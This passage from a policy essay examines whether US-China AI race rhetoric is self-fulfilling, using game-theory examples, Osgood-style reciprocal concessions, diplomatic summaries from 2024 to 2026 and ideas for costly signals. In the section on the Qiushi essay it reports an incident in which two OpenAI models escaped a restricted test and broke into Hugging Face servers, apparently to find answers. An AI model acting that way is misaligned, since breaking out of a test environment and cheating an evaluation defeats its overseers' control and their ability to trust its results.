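6. Americans see this as proof that they were right, and speed up.

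Therefore, the talk brings about the race that it claimed to describe.

Trump and his White House have both talked of an AI race. The public evidence supports the view that Beijing isn't racing, though outsiders can't see secret programmes. If Beijing is racing, American talk can still make the race worse but can't have created it.

Chinese readers hear such talk, as the Shanghai participant's complaint about the 2025 American plan shows, but they may not believe all of it. An official in Beijing who follows American lobbying knows that companies cite competition with China to argue against regulation, and that Washington allows chip sales to the rival it says it must beat. The talk can start a race only if it persuades Chinese leaders of something they hadn't already learned from American spending and export controls.

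They would also have to believe that AGI is possible soon and could be decisive. The Chinese expert in Tokyo suggested that such ideas had little influence on policy in late 2025. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites an NBC News report from that October that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The private beliefs of the country's top leaders are unknown.

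Even leaders who were convinced might not race. Suppose that Belmark suspects Arvonia of racing to AGI and has three options, with these losses:

| Belmark's choice | Loss if Arvonia isn't racing | Loss if Arvonia is racing |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 100 |
| Race | 20 | 70 |
| Follow closely and copy | 5 | 65 |

If copying were impossible, Belmark would do better to race if it put the chance that Arvonia was racing above 40 percent. At exactly 40 percent, carrying on and racing both have an expected loss of 40. Arvonian speeches that raised Belmark's estimate from 30 to 50 percent would therefore start a race, but speeches that raised it from 10 to 30 percent would not. If Arvonia's data centres had already convinced Belmark, it would race without the speeches.

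When Belmark can copy cheaply, racing is never its best choice, because copying costs less in both columns. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a tension in Arbel and Tokson's argument. The more easily AI knowledge leaks, the less reason Beijing has to respond to American talk of a race by racing. Their argument for a self-fulfilling race is strongest if Chinese leaders doubt that they could catch up later.

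There is little evidence that alarm has led Chinese leaders to start an AGI programme. Signs of one would include a central project that took over scarce chips, a deadline for AGI, or a shift of money away from the adoption of AI in factories and hospitals. Beijing's published plans are evidence against such a programme. Its clearest response to Washington has been to build its own chips, which is a reaction to export controls rather than to rhetoric. Kulacki traces the same cycle of American restrictions and Chinese progress back to the sanctions of 1989. Rendall and his co-authors claim that China may feel compelled to race, but they cite a 2024 American magazine article for this rather than a source from Beijing.

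The last step, in which Americans take Chinese action as proof, is easy to believe. They drew strong conclusions from R1 within days of its release, even though a private company built it. A real state programme to build AGI would surely alarm them more.

So talk of a race could plausibly create one, but it has not yet done so. The preprint's finding that Chinese hostility followed American statements adds some support, but a hostile speech takes far fewer resources than a race for AGI.

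### A race without the talk

A race could also begin even if nobody in Washington used the word. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two races that are barely under control, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The companies want customers, investors and researchers, and would keep trying to beat each other even if the government stopped mentioning China. A Chinese planner who ignored speeches and counted data centres could conclude that the United States was racing to AGI.

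Armed forces can react to each other's technology without any talk of a race. Scharre notes that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. The weapons increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either side much advantage.

People can also cut corners without a foreign rival. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. An AI company trying to release a model before its competitor, or before its money runs out, faces the same temptation, and it can cite competition with China as a more respectable reason for rushing.

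## Can the same exchange lead to restraint?

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two hostile powers to reduce tension without first trusting each other. One side would announce a small concession, invite the other to respond with a concession of its own choosing, and then make the promised concession on schedule whatever the other did. It would keep making concessions for a while even if the rival offered none. If the rival reciprocated, the next concession could be larger. If the rival took advantage, the first side would push back just enough to restore the earlier position. No concession was allowed to weaken the country's ability to retaliate if attacked.

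Osgood's method offers a way out when two players who follow tit-for-tat are stuck defecting, scoring 1 point each per round. Suppose Arvonia cooperates while Belmark still follows the rule. In the first round, Arvonia scores 0 and Belmark 5. In the second, Belmark copies Arvonia's cooperation. If Arvonia ignores Belmark's earlier defection and cooperates again, both score 3 from then on; otherwise, they will take turns punishing each other. By continuing to cooperate, Arvonia gives up one point in the first round and gains two in every later round. If Belmark always defects, however, Arvonia loses a point each round it keeps cooperating, so it makes sense to start with a small concession.

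The usual Cold War example is President John F. Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation. The two governments agreed on a hotline ten days after the speech. In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

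Kennedy gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn. The treaty might also have happened without his concession. Kennedy announced in the same speech that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both governments eight months earlier. After the treaty, both continued to test underground and build missiles. The episode shows that rivals can exchange friendly steps quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the first step caused the rest.

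### What the two governments wrote down

American and Chinese officials have made several friendly moves on AI since 2024, but they have often described them differently.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, March and July 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | Help for developing countries to build AI skills and infrastructure | Two non-binding resolutions |
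| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same, in almost the same words | Matching sentences in separate summaries |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for serious AI incidents | Use the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse | Separate summaries with different emphases |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails"; humans in military decisions | AI "always under human control" | A short Chinese summary; no published text on military AI |

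The UN resolutions are the only items in the table for which both governments endorsed the same text. China co-sponsored the American resolution in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one in July. Both apply only to civilian AI. Some rivalry remained even in this exchange, since the Chinese text also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase Beijing could quote against American chip controls.

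The nuclear statement is the closest the two countries have come to Osgood's method. The United States committed itself in 2022 to keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to say the same, and Xi did so with Biden that November. China had no known plan to let a machine launch its missiles, so it gave up little by making the promise. The promise covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system that wrongly reported an incoming attack could still mislead the humans making that decision.

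Official talks had less continuity. The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University. The collection also says that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, though *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody signed anything there. When officials met that September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue. It was the first only under Trump, and the description shows how little had carried over from Geneva.

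### Washington, September 2026

On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The two leaders still agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A channel doesn't limit what anyone builds, so agreeing to one didn't necessarily mean Trump had changed his mind.

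*‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese summary, in which Xi said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse and abuse. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese state magazine, adds that the leaders wanted the countries to use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". It attributes the possible incident channel to American officials. The difference matters because a complaint about guarding against each other is partly about export controls, while an incident channel could operate with all the controls in place.

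The accounts also used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Beijing Review continued to call it artificial intelligence.

Trump and Xi agreed most closely on opposing a slowdown in AI development. ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders rejected calls for one from inside the American technology industry.

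### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's opposition to worldwide rules. The next day, back at the White House, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026), but he didn't say what the guardrails were. The two positions are compatible if he wants a private understanding with Xi, but not if the guardrails are to bind anyone else.

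Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about military AI, though he described the agreement in several ways in one interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He then said the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first version but might not break the last, since a human would have launched the operation.

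Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). China's phrase, "always under human control", is broader than Bessent's because it isn't limited to weapons, but it is also vaguer. Chinese diplomats had already used almost the same words in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The leaders did agree to prepare an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and they could write the AI promises into it.

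### The Qiushi essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that humans didn't expect and might even threaten human survival.

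The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. The rest covers more familiar dangers, such as faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military software that leaves commanders too little time to think. The essay also accuses "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, of damaging trust through export controls and exclusive clubs. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. It doesn't propose slowing AI development.

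Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy, and that the Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". Qiushi's website (求是网) repeated the warning on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Its republication after the summit makes it unlikely that editors had let the sentence through by mistake. The website's shorter version leaves out the attack on export controls, perhaps only because it reproduces the first part of the essay.

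The essay could have been a reply to the American debate, judging by the dates. In early September, three researchers at Anthropic warned that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Chinese readers could learn of the warning within two days from a Global Times report, which Cowhig (2026) translated. Qiushi's website was already following American events in July, when *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026) discussed an accident at OpenAI. Two of the company's models had broken out of a restricted test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, apparently to look for the answers. The article cited Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk on the danger and blamed America's market-led policy.

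But Chinese officials had their own reasons. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that the Anthropic researchers described. The essay is also framed as a commentary on Xi's July speech in Shanghai, in which he called for AI to be safe and controllable. The most likely explanation is that Americans supplied the examples and some of the vocabulary for a concern that Beijing already had.

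That concern isn't mainly about extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put social stability first and cyber threats second and didn't mention extinction. An American negotiator who read only the Qiushi sentence would probably misjudge what Chinese officials most want to talk about.

### How rivalry distorts a friendly signal

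In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down for the sake of safety. Chinese commentators described this as an attempt to contain China. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times, in an article that Sputnik reposted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to the American debate by criticising "fear-mongering".

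Global Times is a state newspaper, but its suspicion had some basis. Amodei had also asked Washington to tighten chip controls on China and to stop Chinese laboratories from training models on American ones. The article cites a Stanford estimate that the best American models were only 2.7 percent ahead. If the gap is that small, a pause by both sides would keep them nearly equal, so it would be a poor way to contain China. But the chip controls would slow only China, and they made the whole proposal look like a trick. Osgood would have advised Amodei to offer a concession first, though a company can't make concessions on its government's behalf.

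The distrust also goes beyond state media. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone. Liu felt compelled to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. Many Americans reason the same way about China. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes their argument that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. He adds that people often make this argument just after admitting they aren't experts on China.

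A warning can even encourage the behaviour it warns against. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

In 2026 American critics also voiced suspicion, treating talks with Chinese scientists as a service to Beijing. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of such unofficial talks since October 2019. The critics can point out that Chinese participants often repeat their government's case. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" and asks nothing comparable of Beijing. But she also writes that experts on both sides share many worries, and American participants can learn this without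 accepting her view of who is to blame.

Hostile language from one country weakens potential support for restraint in the other. The Chinese participant in Shanghai was describing this problem inside China when saying that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan made guardrails harder to argue for. American advocates of safety rules have the same problem whenever a Chinese official talks of seizing the strategic initiative. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, argues for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as cover for protecting American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

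### Are agreements on words worth anything?

Critics can fairly object that these promises require almost no sacrifice and that nobody can check them. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation before pressing a button. Sun, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, accepts that verification is difficult and that neither country will show the other much of its nuclear systems. He also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.

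A promise is weak evidence if an insincere government would make it too. Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival, Arvonia, means to keep humans in charge of its weapons. A sincere Arvonia would certainly say so in public, and an insincere one would say so nine times out of ten. Hearing the statement should raise Belmark's estimate only to about 53 percent. But suppose a sincere Arvonia would let foreign experts watch its tests six times out of ten, and an insincere one only once in twenty. Letting them in should raise Belmark's estimate from 50 percent to 92 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why Belmark should give more weight to acts that an insincere government would find risky than to the wording of a promise.

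Defenders of the talks reply that a channel can be useful even if neither side believes the other's promises. Xiao warns that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunction from an attack as AI systems become more autonomous. If the models in the OpenAI accident had broken into a Chinese company's servers instead of Hugging Face's, officials in Beijing would have had to decide within hours whether the United States was attacking them. A quick explanation from Washington would have been better than silence, even if it didn't convince them.

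This is a good argument for the incident channel but a much weaker one for statements about guardrails. Even a channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, would also start with incidents. In a Chinese-language interview with 澎湃新闻, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), he says that neither country will slow down while the other is free to continue. He proposes that the two first monitor and respond to accidents together, then bring in other countries. He also notes that China's safety framework of September 2026 names loss of control as a risk, so the subject is already acceptable in Beijing. His starting point seems better than Qiushi's, because cooperating on flood warnings may build goodwill between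 officials but won't teach them how the other side behaves when one of its models goes wrong.

### What would count as a costly signal?

A costly signal is an act that gives up something of value, so a government that was bluffing would be unlikely to take it. None of the moves from 2024 to 2026 clearly qualifies. The acts below would, and the rival could at least partly verify each one.

| Act | Cost to the side that takes it | How the rival could check |
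|---|---|---|
| Report a serious failure of one's own model within days | Embarrassment, and clues to what the model can do | Compare the report with traces on the affected systems |
| Let foreign experts watch safety tests of a leading model | Some technical secrets | See the tests directly, though not any models kept hidden |
| Suspend a planned export control for six months | Help for the rival's industry | Licences and customs records |
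| Pause the largest training runs for a fixed period | Part of a technical lead | Electricity use and satellite images, though only roughly |

The first is closest to Osgood's idea of a small opening concession. OpenAI has already publicly disclosed an accident, but as a company rather than a government. A Chinese disclosure of a comparable failure would be especially informative, because Qiushi's July article drew a lesson about American policy from an American accident.

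A concession is a poor signal of goodwill if the other side doesn't much want it. Bessent said that China could buy Nvidia's H200 chips with a licence but had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own. Bad timing can also weaken a signal. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. It may have had good security reasons, but Chinese officials had to judge Trump's talk of guardrails in light of a restriction only days old.

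The fourth act in the table would be the most convincing, but it is out of reach for now because neither government could be sure that the other had stopped. More than 1,300 employees of Western AI companies have asked Washington to support work on this problem. In a statement quoted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, they call for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Funding such tools would cost little compared with a data centre and would not commit either country to a pause. If Washington shared the results with Beijing, the effort would also be harder to dismiss as a plan to slow only China.
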